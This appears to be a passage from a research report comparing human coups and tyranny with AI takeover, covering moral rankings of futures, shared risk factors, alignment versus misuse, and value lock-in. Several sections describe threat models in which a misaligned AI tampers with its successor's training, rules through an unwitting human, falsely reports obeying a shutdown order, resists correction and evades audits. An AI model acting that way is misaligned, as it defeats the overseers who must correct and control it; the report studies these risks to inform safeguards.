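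Greenblatt and Barnett agree that value doesn't require humans. In Greenblatt's ideal future, hardly any resources go to running literal humans, because the resources would have better uses. He thinks a trillionth of the total would be enough to let everyone live as long as they liked, though he is open to giving them as much as a thousandth. He would be fairly happy to give the universe to aliens, which he thinks would achieve 50% to 90% of the value humans would. Barnett finds it odd to rate aliens above AI, since AI learns from human writing and people will try hard to align it. Greenblatt answers that he is rating only AI systems that have taken over, and he sees a takeover as evidence of bad values. Barnett doesn't think it is strong evidence.

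### Futures worse than nothing

All the guesses in the table are positive, but a tyrant or an indifferent AI could leave a future worse than an empty one. A simple model subtracts the harm from the good.

Value = share of resources used well − w × share used to cause suffering

Here w is the ratio of how bad the most intense suffering is to how good the greatest happiness is, given the same resources. The commenter in Neyman's thread guesses that w is about 5. Suppose a vengeful ruler uses 5% of the galaxy for a happy court and 2% to torment digital versions of his enemies. The value is 0.05 − 5 × 0.02 = −0.05, so this future is worse than an empty one, even though he devotes more than twice as many resources to happiness as to torment.

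An indifferent AI would cause suffering only where it was useful. Suppose a thousandth of its resources go to workers who suffer a tenth as intensely as the ruler's victims, and nothing it does has any value. The total is then −5 × 0.001 × 0.1, or −0.0005. This is a hundredth as bad as the tyranny, though it could still involve more suffering than all of human history. The commenter likewise expects that, for the same resources, incidental suffering would be much less bad than the greatest happiness would be good. Another participant guesses that the expected value of a universe under misaligned AI is negative, partly because he gives some weight to views that make suffering especially important.

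Greenblatt also estimates that roughly 0.5% of all the resources anyone ever uses, in this universe and any others, goes to deliberate suffering, which he calls "optimized suffering". This figure includes what other civilizations do, so it isn't a forecast for human or AI rule. But if the same fraction applied to a human future that used 15% of its resources well, that future would be worse than an empty one for anyone who sets w above 30 (0.15 ÷ 0.005).

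In both invented examples, an empty future is better than the one with a ruler. Like Forethought, the commenter accepts that aliens might use the space we leave unsettled. He therefore considers misaligned AI somewhat worse than a universe that nobody from Earth settles, but considerably better than one whose resources nobody ever uses.

A reply to the forum question *Could it be more important to improve human values than to make sure AI is aligned?* takes the more common view that most dystopias are preferable to extinction, though it grants that this is debatable. Most people under the worst dictatorships have presumably wanted to go on living. This is good evidence about their own lives, but not about whether a future is worth having if its ruler also creates billions of minds in order to hurt them. Even if such a future would be worse than extinction, extinction would not be a sensible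 aim, because both human control and AI succession could also turn out well.

### How the ranking depends on moral theory

Four invented futures illustrate how much the answer depends on what one values.

- **Earthbound dictator.** A dictator and his successors rule Earth's people for ever. Most lives are tolerable, and space stays empty.
- **Spacefaring dictator.** Life on Earth is the same, but the dictator also spends 10% of the galaxy's resources on new, happy digital minds and 1% on creating others to torture.
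- **Paperclips.** An AI kills everyone quickly and fills the galaxy with paperclips, using machines that feel nothing.
- **Reservation.** An AI leaves people free to govern themselves on Earth and fills the rest of the galaxy with paperclips, also using machines that feel nothing.

| Moral view | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarian, with w = 5 | Spacefaring dictator, reservation, earthbound dictator, paperclips |
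| Person-affecting, counting only people alive today | Reservation, the two dictators tied, paperclips |
| Suffering-focused, counting only suffering | Paperclips, reservation, earthbound dictator, spacefaring dictator |
| Self-government for each person, and nothing else | Reservation, the other three tied |

For a total utilitarian, the spacefaring dictator comes first, with a value of 0.10 − 5 × 0.01, or 0.05, because nothing that happens on one planet can match a tenth of a galaxy. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the theory. If w were above 10, the dictator's future would have negative value and come last. On a critical-level view, which is similar to total utilitarianism, a new life improves the world only if it is good enough to pass some threshold. Bentham's Bulldog notes that a galaxy full of barely happy minds could be the best future for a total utilitarian and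 worse than nothing on a critical-level view, so a well-meaning AI or human ruler who chose the wrong theory could lose nearly all the value of the future.

Person-affecting views count only what happens to particular people, which in the simplest version means people alive now. On that version, extinction is a disaster because it kills them, and the empty galaxy is no loss. Greenblatt, by contrast, doesn't think literal extinction would make a full AI takeover much worse. But the simplest version also gives no weight to the minds that the spacefaring dictator tortures, since none of them exists yet, and Greenblatt finds that very implausible. A common fix is to count future suffering but not future happiness, which makes the spacefaring dictator the worst outcome. Greenblatt adds that even people who care only about those now alive could want whole galaxies, to run vast numbers of happy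 copies of them. Since almost no one wants this, he thinks the real disagreement is about whether each additional resource adds as much value as the one before.

Barnett's figures reflect a concern for people alive today. He values aligned AI at only 50% if it arrives in a century, because the people, communities and values he cares about will largely be gone by then. If the chance of alignment is p, building AI now is worth (15 + 85p)% on his figures. Waiting a century is worth at most 50%, even if it guarantees alignment, so building now is better whenever p is above about 41%. A total utilitarian who expects the galaxies to last for billions of years would lose almost nothing by waiting, if civilization survived the wait.

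On a suffering-focused view, the paperclip galaxy is the best of the four futures because it contains no one who could suffer. People with milder versions of the view accept some suffering for enough happiness, so they might prefer the reservation. A suffering-focused view gives a strong reason to fear human tyranny in particular, since people are more likely than AI systems to want revenge. The ranking would change if the AI needed workers who could feel pain, because the paperclip galaxy might then contain more suffering than any dictator would cause on Earth.

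If self-government is what matters, the ranking of the four futures depends on who should govern. If every person should have a say, only the reservation is acceptable. If humanity should steer civilization, both dictators might rank above the reservation, because a human would still be deciding. If digital minds should also have a say, ordinary human control may be unacceptable too. Bentham's Bulldog argues that keeping humans in power would disenfranchise far more beings than handing power over, and that digital minds, if given the vote, would eventually make nearly every decision.

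He compares a handover to electing representatives, but voters can remove representatives who disappoint them. He recognizes this problem and wants any early handover to include a legal way for humans to take power back. He also suspects that democratic participation matters mainly because it leads to good decisions, and that the benefit to billions of digital minds would outweigh the loss of one person's vote. Someone who regards self-government as a right would reject that trade-off no matter how many digital minds benefited.

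## Whether the human and AI failures are linked

A tyrant and a misaligned AI are easier to compare if they are separate dangers, each with its own probability and harm, but they may be linked in four ways. First, the same cause may raise both risks, as when two companies in a race skip the tests that would have revealed an AI's secret loyalty or bad goals. Second, one takeover may prevent the other, as when a dictator closes every rival AI project, including one that would have gone wrong. Third, an AI and a human may take power together, and the AI may be the actual ruler, acting through a president who believes he is in charge. Fourth, a measure that lowers one risk may raise the other, as training AI to obey its operator may do.

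### Causes the two dangers share

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain how a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would make superintelligence harder to control. Developers would have less time to work on alignment, and companies would move money and people away from safety. Secrecy would keep the public from debating the risks and the two countries from cooperating on research that both need. Programmers might also loosen restraints on their systems to gain speed. The paper quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

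The same race would help a would-be tyrant. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to build a lead over China and use part of it to work on alignment, partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues think his fear reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. In turn, if one person could use AI to take over the world, everyone would have a stronger reason to hurry, because winning the race would be worth more and losing it would be more frightening.

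This shared cause may be weaker than it sounds. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that the US has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls. They also worry that American talk of a race could start one.

Rapid automation of AI research is another cause that the two failures share. In Forethought's secret loyalties scenario, an executive orders AI researchers to build hidden obedience into the next generation of systems. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a misaligned AI might likewise tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own aims, and would have ample opportunity if nobody guarded against it. Both the executive and the AI would benefit from having few humans check the laboratory's work.

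War can have a similar effect. An army under pressure may let AI read its secret communications and issue commands. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), this would give a misaligned system more information about its surroundings and more power to pursue its aims. The AI would also replace some of the officers who might have refused to take part in a coup.

Market concentration also links the dangers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses used through direct software connections. A fault or a secret loyalty in one supplier's models could therefore affect many companies at once.

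These are plausible mechanisms, but nobody has measured how strongly they link the two risks. Some evidence could also raise the estimate of one risk while lowering the other. For example, if tests showed that advanced AI often ignores its instructions, AI takeover would look more likely, but a plotter would have less reason to trust AI with a coup.

### When a correlation changes the choice

Correlation alone does not change a one-off comparison between human control and AI succession. The expected value of each depends on how likely it is to fail, not on whether the other would fail in the same circumstances.

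Suppose human control would fail in 20 of 100 possible futures and AI succession in 50. If the failures are independent, both options would fail in 10 futures. If they share causes, both might fail in 18.

| | Unrelated failures | Strongly linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| Futures in which human control would fail | 20 | 20 |
| Futures in which AI succession would fail | 50 | 50 |
| Futures in which both would fail | 10 | 18 |
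| Expected value of choosing human control now, for good | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected value of choosing AI succession now, for good | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that succession would go well if human control is failing | 50% | 10% |
| Expected value of keeping control and handing over only if it fails | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Human control is the better choice in both columns for anyone who must make a permanent choice now. The correlation matters to someone who can wait and learn. If the failures are unrelated, a handover to AI would still have a one in two chance of success when a tyranny is seen forming. If they are strongly linked, the tyranny is evidence that the available AI is bad too, and the chance falls to one in ten. Handing over to AI is then a much less valuable fallback, even on the table's generous assumption that a handover is still possible when the tyranny appears and that nothing is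 lost before then.

Shared causes also matter when one measure affects both risks. Slowing a race, for example, might reduce the risk of tyranny by two percentage points and the risk of AI takeover by five. Someone who considered only tyranny would undervalue slowing the race. A different measure might make tyranny more likely, and someone who considered only AI takeover might not notice.

### Whether a coup would forestall an AI takeover

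In the online post announcing the coups report, Davidson claimed that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter objected that a coup might then be the best thing that could happen, because it would end the race that creates most of the risk from AI and be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover.

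To see the commenter's point, suppose an AI takeover would lose all of the future's value, a human takeover would lose 10% of it, and the chance of an AI takeover without a coup is 0.30.

Expected loss without a coup = 0.30 × 1 = 0.30

Loss after a coup that prevents any AI takeover = 0.10

Apparent saving = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the coups report, replied that coups would succeed mostly in futures that would otherwise have escaped AI takeover. A plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him, and he can't easily have people oversee it, since most people would oppose him. A misaligned AI could then take the power for itself. If it hands the power to the plotter instead, alignment has probably gone well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

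If the risk of AI takeover in those futures was only 0.05, the coup does harm.

Expected loss without a coup = 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

Loss after the coup = 0.10

Cost of the coup = 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05

The 30% and 5% figures for the risk of AI takeover are compatible. Suppose AI is obedient in 60 of 100 futures and takes over in 3 of them, and is disobedient in the other 40 and takes over in 27. The overall risk is then 30%, but a plotter can succeed only in the 60 futures where AI is obedient, and the risk in those is 5%.

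A plotter who doesn't know whether his AI is obedient faces even worse odds. If he attempts a coup in all 100 futures, and the disobedient AI always uses the attempt to take power for itself, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46, compared with 0.30 if he does nothing. His attempt would make an AI takeover more likely overall, even though a successful coup might have prevented one.

Another participant disputed Finnveden's claim that little risk of AI takeover would remain after a coup, arguing that the coup would end the race within one country but reckless competition with other countries might continue. Finnveden answered that AI able to stage a coup would already be very powerful, so a country with a large lead could probably end the international race as well. He conceded that this argument fails if the race is close.

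The participant also thought the AI's obedience would be weaker evidence than Finnveden supposed. A misaligned AI that had found a human useful for taking over the United States might keep using him while it gathered more power. Moreover, a successful coup would show that the world had neglected easy precautions, including security and audits, against something almost nobody wants. Security and audits would also have reduced the risk from AI, and a society that careless had probably neglected alignment too.

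The last objection makes the coup look better in one respect and worse in another. It suggests that there was a larger AI risk for the coup to remove, but also that more of this risk would remain afterwards. If r is the chance of an AI takeover after the coup,

Expected loss after a coup = r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0.10

Suppose the risk without a coup is 0.20. If the coup removes all of that risk, the expected loss falls to 0.10. If it removes half, the loss is 0.19, hardly an improvement. If it removes none, the loss rises to 0.28. A coup can remove the risk from rival projects by closing them, but it does little about the risk from the AI that carried it out, because the new ruler depends on that AI.

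The commenter's case also relies on human takeover being only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. If it were at least as bad, as Davidson suspects, even a coup that eliminated the AI risk could not reduce the expected loss.

### A ruler who only seems to be in charge

Finnveden's opponent described a mixed case, in which an AI lets a human ruler stay in place for as long as he is useful, perhaps because it needs someone whom foreign governments will recognize and negotiate with. Finnveden noted that whether this counts as human or AI takeover is a matter of definition and doesn't change how much a coup reduces the danger. If an AI ends up in control after 3 of 10 successful coups, we could record 10 human takeovers, 3 of which later failed, or 7 human takeovers and 3 AI ones, but the outcomes are the same. This report counts the mixed case as AI succession once the AI's power to steer the future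 is lasting and the ruler can no longer take it back.

The ruler might not realize that he doesn't control the AI. While his wishes and the AI's aims agree, the AI carries out every order, and his power looks complete. He would find out only by ordering something that the AI opposed, such as switching itself off. Even then, it might persuade him to withdraw the order or falsely report that it had obeyed. Audits by people who don't depend on the AI would be a better test, but a usurper has reasons to keep such people away from his AI.

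A misaligned AI could also work through several ambitious people at once. One participant in the discussion compared this to the Spanish conquistadors, who gained power by allying with rival local groups. An AI might offer one politician votes and another a secret police force, becoming more necessary to each. If honest courts and officials made it hard for people to seize power illegally, the AI would find fewer such allies, so these safeguards would also help defend against AI.

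### The dilemma between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine a possible dilemma about AI more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Its steps are roughly these.

1. Such an AI would be able to dominate humanity.
2. If it is misaligned, it has a reason to do so, because power helps with most aims and humans might interfere.
3. If it is aligned with some people, they can use it to dominate everyone else.
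4. Developers must build either misaligned or aligned AI, so they risk a catastrophe in both cases.

The argument that misaligned AI would seek power is disputed. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has argued that extreme power does not necessarily serve a goal better than moderate power, and that trying to disempower humanity has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for an AI far superior to us, and that an open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure" gives an AI reason to want ever more resources. Others suggest that AI may act on many learned habits instead of planning for one goal. One reply is that highly capable AI will probably plan because planning is so useful, and that even habits learned for their usefulness could include seeking power.

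They accept that these replies make the danger plausible without proving it. A misaligned AI with limited goals might pose much less risk. Still, they compare building a misaligned AI to learning that vastly superior aliens are on their way to Earth. We might think the visit far too dangerous even if we knew nothing about the aliens' intentions.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the strict dilemma because aligned AI does not by definition invite misuse. They argue that the risk of misuse depends on whom the AI is aligned with. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that a fully aligned AI does whatever its operators want, including harm, but alignment can have a wider target. If an AI serves only a company's directors, they can use it against everyone else. An AI could instead give proper weight to the interests of every being with moral standing, which would leave nobody outside the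 group it serves.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find a trade-off in practice between aligning AI and preventing its misuse, because the methods that align an AI with everyone can also align it with a dictator. Anyone who can type to a model can try to get around its restraints with prompts, while retraining it takes special access and directly altering its internal representations takes access to its weights. Developers have all of this access, and a government could force them to use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, though how much is an empirical question. They examine only a few techniques and say the field may soon change. They also think alignment may be worth pursuing even if the trade-off is unavoidable.

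### Obedience and good values

An intent-aligned AI, which tries to do what its operator wants, avoids the misalignment half of the dilemma but not the misuse half. A value-aligned AI, which has good values of its own and may refuse orders, can avoid both, but only if its makers get the values right. If the values are wrong, the AI may refuse correction as firmly as it would have refused to help a tyrant.

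| Kind of AI | When a ruler orders it to cancel elections | When its makers discover a mistake in its training |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-aligned with the ruler | It helps him | It accepts correction if he wants it to |
| Value-aligned, with good values | It refuses | It probably helps to correct the mistake |
| Meant to be value-aligned, but with bad values | It may help or refuse, depending on its values | It may resist correction |

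Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung draw a related distinction between static and dynamic alignment. Suppose an AI takes on a new president's goals when she sincerely wants to uphold the constitution. If she later decides to rule for life, a statically aligned AI keeps her old goals, which makes it harder for her to misuse, while a dynamically aligned AI adopts her new ones. But static alignment also preserves early mistakes. If people later learned better, they would need an AI that could learn with them.

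Corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction, can also both help and harm. It lets a careful developer repair a bad aim, but it also lets a usurper replace a good one. An AI's tendency to protect its own goals makes AI takeover more dangerous but could make some kinds of misuse harder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest studying whether developers could use that tendency against misuse without increasing the risk of takeover too much.

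A compromise would be an AI that obeys ordinary orders, refuses illegal ones, and otherwise takes no action. This would stop a ruler whose whole army consisted of such systems, but it might not stop a plotter who secretly controlled a few of them. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of a military's AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. He draws on Naunihal Singh's account of past coups, in which the plotters' main task was to convince other soldiers that they had already won. A small force could seize the important buildings and announce its victory, and nobody would want to be the first to resist.

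AI systems that did resist a coup would be a stronger defence, but they would have to judge who was breaking the law and use force based on that judgement. If they judged wrongly, or had bad aims, they would be carrying out a coup of their own. Making them wise enough to judge well could also make them more capable of seizing power. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a similar conflict between researchers who want AI to show better social judgement and those who fear takeover, who may object because such improvements make AI more competent.

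### Safeguards that help with both risks

Forethought lists alignment audits, transparency about what AI can do, monitoring of its behaviour, and security against tampering among the measures that reduce the risk of both coups and AI takeover. These measures help with both because each threat involves powerful AI with a purpose its overseers don't know about. Whether a human or an accident of training put that purpose there matters less to an auditor, at least at first.

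Checking that an AI is obedient does not automatically guard against human misuse. An audit that asks only whether an AI follows its developer's instructions would pass an AI that was obediently helping the developer plan a coup. Auditors therefore have to check whom the AI obeys as well as whether it obeys, and they must not answer to anyone they may need to accuse.

| Measure | Effect on human takeover | Effect on AI takeover |
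|---|---|---|
| Independent alignment audits | Can reveal secret loyalties | Can reveal unintended aims |
| Security for models and training | Makes tampering harder for insiders and foreign states | Makes it harder for an AI to pass its aims to a successor |
| Transparency about capabilities and computing power | Warns others that one group is pulling ahead | Warns others of dangerous systems |
| Clear rules for AI in government and the army | Limit what a leader can order | Limit what an AI can do unasked |
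| Slowing the race | Gives institutions time to prepare | Gives researchers time for alignment |
| Training AI to obey its operator | Probably raises the risk | Probably lowers the risk |
| One centralized AI project | Probably raises the risk | May lower the risk |
| Releasing powerful models for anyone to download | Spreads power but helps more people misuse it | Helps independent safety research but makes unsafe use harder to prevent |

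Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that institutional measures, such as outside risk assessments before release and clear liability for harm, usually reduce the risks of both misuse and AI takeover, or at least don't reduce one by increasing the other. They therefore favour giving these measures more weight than narrow technical ones. They also think institutions can do more about misuse than about a sudden AI takeover, because a sufficiently powerful AI could overcome any social arrangement once it was free to act.

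Research on robustness, which keeps an AI's behaviour steady when someone tries to trick it, also looks promising to them, since it doesn't directly give anyone new ways to change an AI's goals. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment methods with rivals, as the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would lower the risk that a rival's AI takes over, which is a threat to everyone. But if alignment methods also help misuse, sharing them would give some autocrats more reliable AI, so methods that detect bad aims may be safer to share than methods that instil obedience.

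Whether to centralize AI development is much disputed. One participant in the discussion of the coups report guessed that centralizing it in a single project would make human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely. Suppose it cut the chance of AI takeover from 15% to 10% and raised the chance of human takeover from 5% to 10%. If an AI takeover loses all value and a human takeover loses 10% of it, the expected loss falls from 15.5% to 11%. If an AI takeover loses 80% and a human takeover loses 90%, the expected loss rises from 16.5% to 17%. People who agree about every probability could therefore still disagree about whether to centralize, because they expect different losses from each kind of takeover.

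Releasing powerful models to everyone would weaken a monopoly, but it would also let more people remove the models' safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither concentrated nor widespread access is safe in itself, and that the result depends on whether anyone can hold the users to account and contest their decisions.

Fear of a coup can also produce bad safeguards. A leader might respond by putting political allies in charge of AI companies, or by speeding up the race to stop the other side from winning. Either would be a step towards the concentration of power the leader claimed to fear.

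Finnveden warns that anyone who thinks a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover must check how each safeguard against coups affects the risk of AI takeover. For them, a safeguard that cut the risk of a coup by five percentage points would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of AI takeover by more than half a point. He thinks the effect will vary widely between safeguards. If fear of coups led governments to demand many more audits, for example, both risks would fall.

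## Whether each failure could be undone

Safeguards against a takeover matter most if the takeover would be permanent, because a failure that people later reversed might do little harm to the long-term future.

A failure can be hard to undo for different reasons. There may be nobody left who would undo it, as when an AI kills every human and turns the galaxy into paperclips. People may want to undo it but lack the power, as under a surveillance dictatorship. Or those with the power to undo it may not want to, like a dictator who could call an election but never does.

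The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilization's future are almost impossible to change. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), objects that such definitions leave out a dictator who could change everything at any time but is unwilling to. He prefers the definition that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). By their definition, an event locks in some feature of the future if the long-run outcome was notably uncertain before the event and much less uncertain afterwards. They admit that this does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled convictions of a society that has thought hard and remains open to argument.

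### How AI could preserve a ruler's aims

Finnveden and colleagues argue that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a group with enough power could build an institution that pursued almost any chosen aim for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They do not estimate how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

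The institution would have to preserve the aim itself. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they would have thought of genetic engineering, but a ruler with AGI could store a mind that understood his aims and restart it whenever a hard case arose. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

Digital copies can also be used to correct one another. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each bit, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next check. Taking the majority value gives the wrong bit only if at least two copies have flipped, which has a chance of about 3 in a trillion. Storing the mind in several distant places would also protect it from fires and earthquakes.

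The institution would also have to carry out the aim faithfully. That requires aligned AI, but Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of the alignment problem would be enough. The AI would need only human-level ability. It wouldn't have to outperform unaligned systems, because a dominant ruler could ban them, and its values could differ slightly from his. He could therefore use slow and expensive alignment methods.

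An AI's aims might still drift as it learned about the world. The ruler could regularly reset his systems to a version he had tested. For a major decision, he could restart many copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order and see whether they agreed. If some argument reliably changed the copies' aims, he could keep them from considering it. A sufficiently anxious ruler could halt all philosophy, or even all technological change, so that no unfamiliar question came up.

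Finally, the institution must be able to survive attacks, revolts and natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AI would do all the essential work, so strikes and mutinies would not threaten the institution. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger people mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, so they would be less dangerous to machines running on nuclear power.

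The ruler could even assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. A hundredfold fall in price, which might take one decade or several at past rates, would bring this below $1,000 a year. He might not need to watch people so closely if he could stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or escaping into space.

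Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about preservation and defence solid. They are less sure about faithful execution, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could avoid new questions by stagnating.

### Where the argument is weakest

World dominance is a demanding assumption. 80,000 Hours notes in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that no totalitarian state has come close to it, and in *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at much less than 1%. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, also doubts that one power would take over, and adds that even a dominant power would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens might end a lock-in,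 but a billion years is longer than animals have existed.

Hanson also denies that immortality keeps values stable. His examples are firms, cities and nations, which can outlive any person but change their values, and old software, which stops working even though it can be copied perfectly. Firms and nations are poor comparisons, because nobody can reset the people in them. Software is a better comparison, but a program usually fails because the systems around it have changed. A ruler could prevent this by forbidding change, though any rival he had overlooked could then overtake him.

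Experiments have begun to test how well AI agents keep to a goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximize profit in a simulated stock market while news and messages pressed them to invest in greener companies. Every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to its goal for 30 rounds. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted, and showed them the record of its conduct. Several models that had resisted the pressure copied the drift. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient in the tests.

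This suggests a problem with restarting the original mind to settle hard cases. The restarted mind would not have drifted, but it would have to learn what had happened since its last use, perhaps from a system that had already drifted. Still, Menon and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 for only ten rounds after the change of agent, and one model did well. A ruler with decades to work on the problem might solve it.

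A ruler's cruelty might make his AI less reliable. According to *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents were much more likely to break a rule that opposed values such as privacy and security than one that served them. If later systems behave the same way, they would stop following a surveillance state's orders sooner than a decent government's, unless the ruler could train such values out of his AI.

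Enforcement is also hard, even with accurate surveillance. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) consider a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. If the police pursue everyone flagged, they create new enemies, but if they demand stronger evidence, they miss real threats. Citizens also learn to avoid suspicion, and officials falsify their reports. During the pandemic, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank customers' health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anger at such controls contributed to the nationwide demonstrations of 2022, and the Chinese government soon abandoned most of the restrictions.

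Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no improvement in AI will remove this dilemma. That is probably true for governments that still need their citizens' labour and tolerance. A ruler who needed neither could tolerate the resentment of 10,000 innocent people. He would also not need to predict who was disloyal if he could stop anyone who started building a bomb. AI administrators would have no careers to protect by falsifying reports.

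*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because AI agents may break the law or turn against the regime while job losses leave more citizens disaffected. This should give a dictator's subjects little comfort, because if his AI is powerful and nobody can align it, the AI is his most likely successor, as Finnveden and colleagues also conclude.

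### A dictator with obedient AI and an AI that rules for itself

Finnveden and colleagues decline to discuss lock-in after an AI takeover. Much of their argument seems to apply to that case too, but the possible sources of change differ.

| Possible source of change | Dictator with obedient AI | AI that rules for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the ruler | Medicine might postpone it, and AI might enforce his wishes afterwards | Does not age, and copies survive accidents |
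| Change of mind | Possible at any time | Possible if its aims are vague or conflicting |
| Quarrels over who rules next | Likely if he dies without a secure heir | Possible between copies or with a successor system |
| Other humans | Probably survive and may resist | May all be dead |
| Rival powers | Other states and their AI | Other AI systems, and any humans who still command AI |
| Drift | His AI may move away from his aims | Its copies may move apart |

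Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. An army that cannot mutiny would help a dictator far more. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite Caplan's view that leaders' deaths were the main cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, so a dictator with such an army would gain more from long life than past dictators could.

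MacAskill imagines Stalin living on as a digital mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies might still quarrel, because each would care about its own happiness and might want to be the one in charge. Copies of an AI that wanted only more paperclips would have no such quarrel, but copies of an AI that wanted a high score for itself might, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did interfere with one another.

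A ruling AI would also have to align its successors. It could preserve its aims by never building a more capable system, but only if no rival built such a system either. It would have an advantage over human developers because it could use an exact copy of itself to check each new system. A dictator who wanted an AI to do this checking would first have to instill his aims in it, even though its mind would be of a different kind from his own.

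The dictator is more likely than an AI with conflicting aims to change his mind in a direction we would welcome. He shares most human feelings, may grow bored or guilty, and could hand power back. But MacAskill thinks serious moral reflection becomes less likely under a dictatorship, because nobody could make the ruler answer an objection. The AI might also revise its aims, but we have no particular reason to expect the result to be better for us.

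### Whether survival leaves a chance of recovery

In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note on human and AI takeover, a commenter argued that a tyranny leaves open the possibility of a better world, whereas human extinction ends it forever. But a tyrant with perfect enforcement would also end that possibility, however long his subjects wanted freedom.

A tyranny with only a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing each year would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. To be permanent, a regime has to keep reducing its risk of collapse.

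MacAskill thinks this could happen through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. At that rate, a government that survived 17 such periods would have lasted more than a million years.

Risk stays at 10% in every period: chance of surviving 17 periods = 0.9^17 ≈ 17%

Risk halves in every period: chance of never collapsing = 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81%

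The regime eventually falls in the first case and probably never falls in the second. Nobody knows which is closer to what a real ruler could achieve, so the chance of recovery could be large or close to zero, depending on how quickly a regime learned from its narrow escapes.

A tyranny can also fall without society recovering. Most past autocracies that fell gave way to another autocracy, and the new rulers might inherit the surveillance system intact. If star systems became much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claimed them during the tyranny might keep them long after it ended.

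Human extinction may not leave the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, our part of the universe would stay empty in a quarter of cases.

This applies much better to a plague than to an AI takeover. An AI that killed everyone and spread through the galaxy would occupy the space that a later species or aliens might have used. That would be harder to undo than a plague, and probably harder than a tyranny. If the AI left people alive on Earth, they could take advantage of any breakdown in its control, but they would face an opponent more capable than any dictator's police.

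The commenter is therefore right that human survival improves the odds of recovery, but how much this matters depends on how well the tyrant can enforce control. If enforcement were flawless, the survivors would have no chance of recovery, and their survival would matter only for the lives they led under the tyrant.

### Manipulated values and destructive misuse

Manipulated people may be able to change course but not want to. Most of the effect of today's AI persuasion seems to fade within months, though Hackenburg and colleagues still detected a little of it in their 2026 follow-up. Books, foreigners and stubborn dissenters also help people notice that they have been manipulated.

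AGI could remove these remedies. MacAskill expects that most subjects of a future dictatorship would be AI systems designed to support it, so the ruler might not need to spy on them. People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and others might follow under social pressure. Once everyone had done this, nobody would want to go back, even though nobody had died or lost the vote. Recovery could still be possible if a minority declined the alteration and the majority left them alone.

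Destructive misuse is easier to recover from, unless it kills everyone or leads to permanent emergency rule, because the attacker usually has no lasting regime to defend.

### Good values that nobody can correct

An AI that was meant to be value-aligned but had bad values and refused correction could lock those values in, even if no tyrant was involved and the AI was not obviously malicious. People would have trusted it because it was incorruptible.

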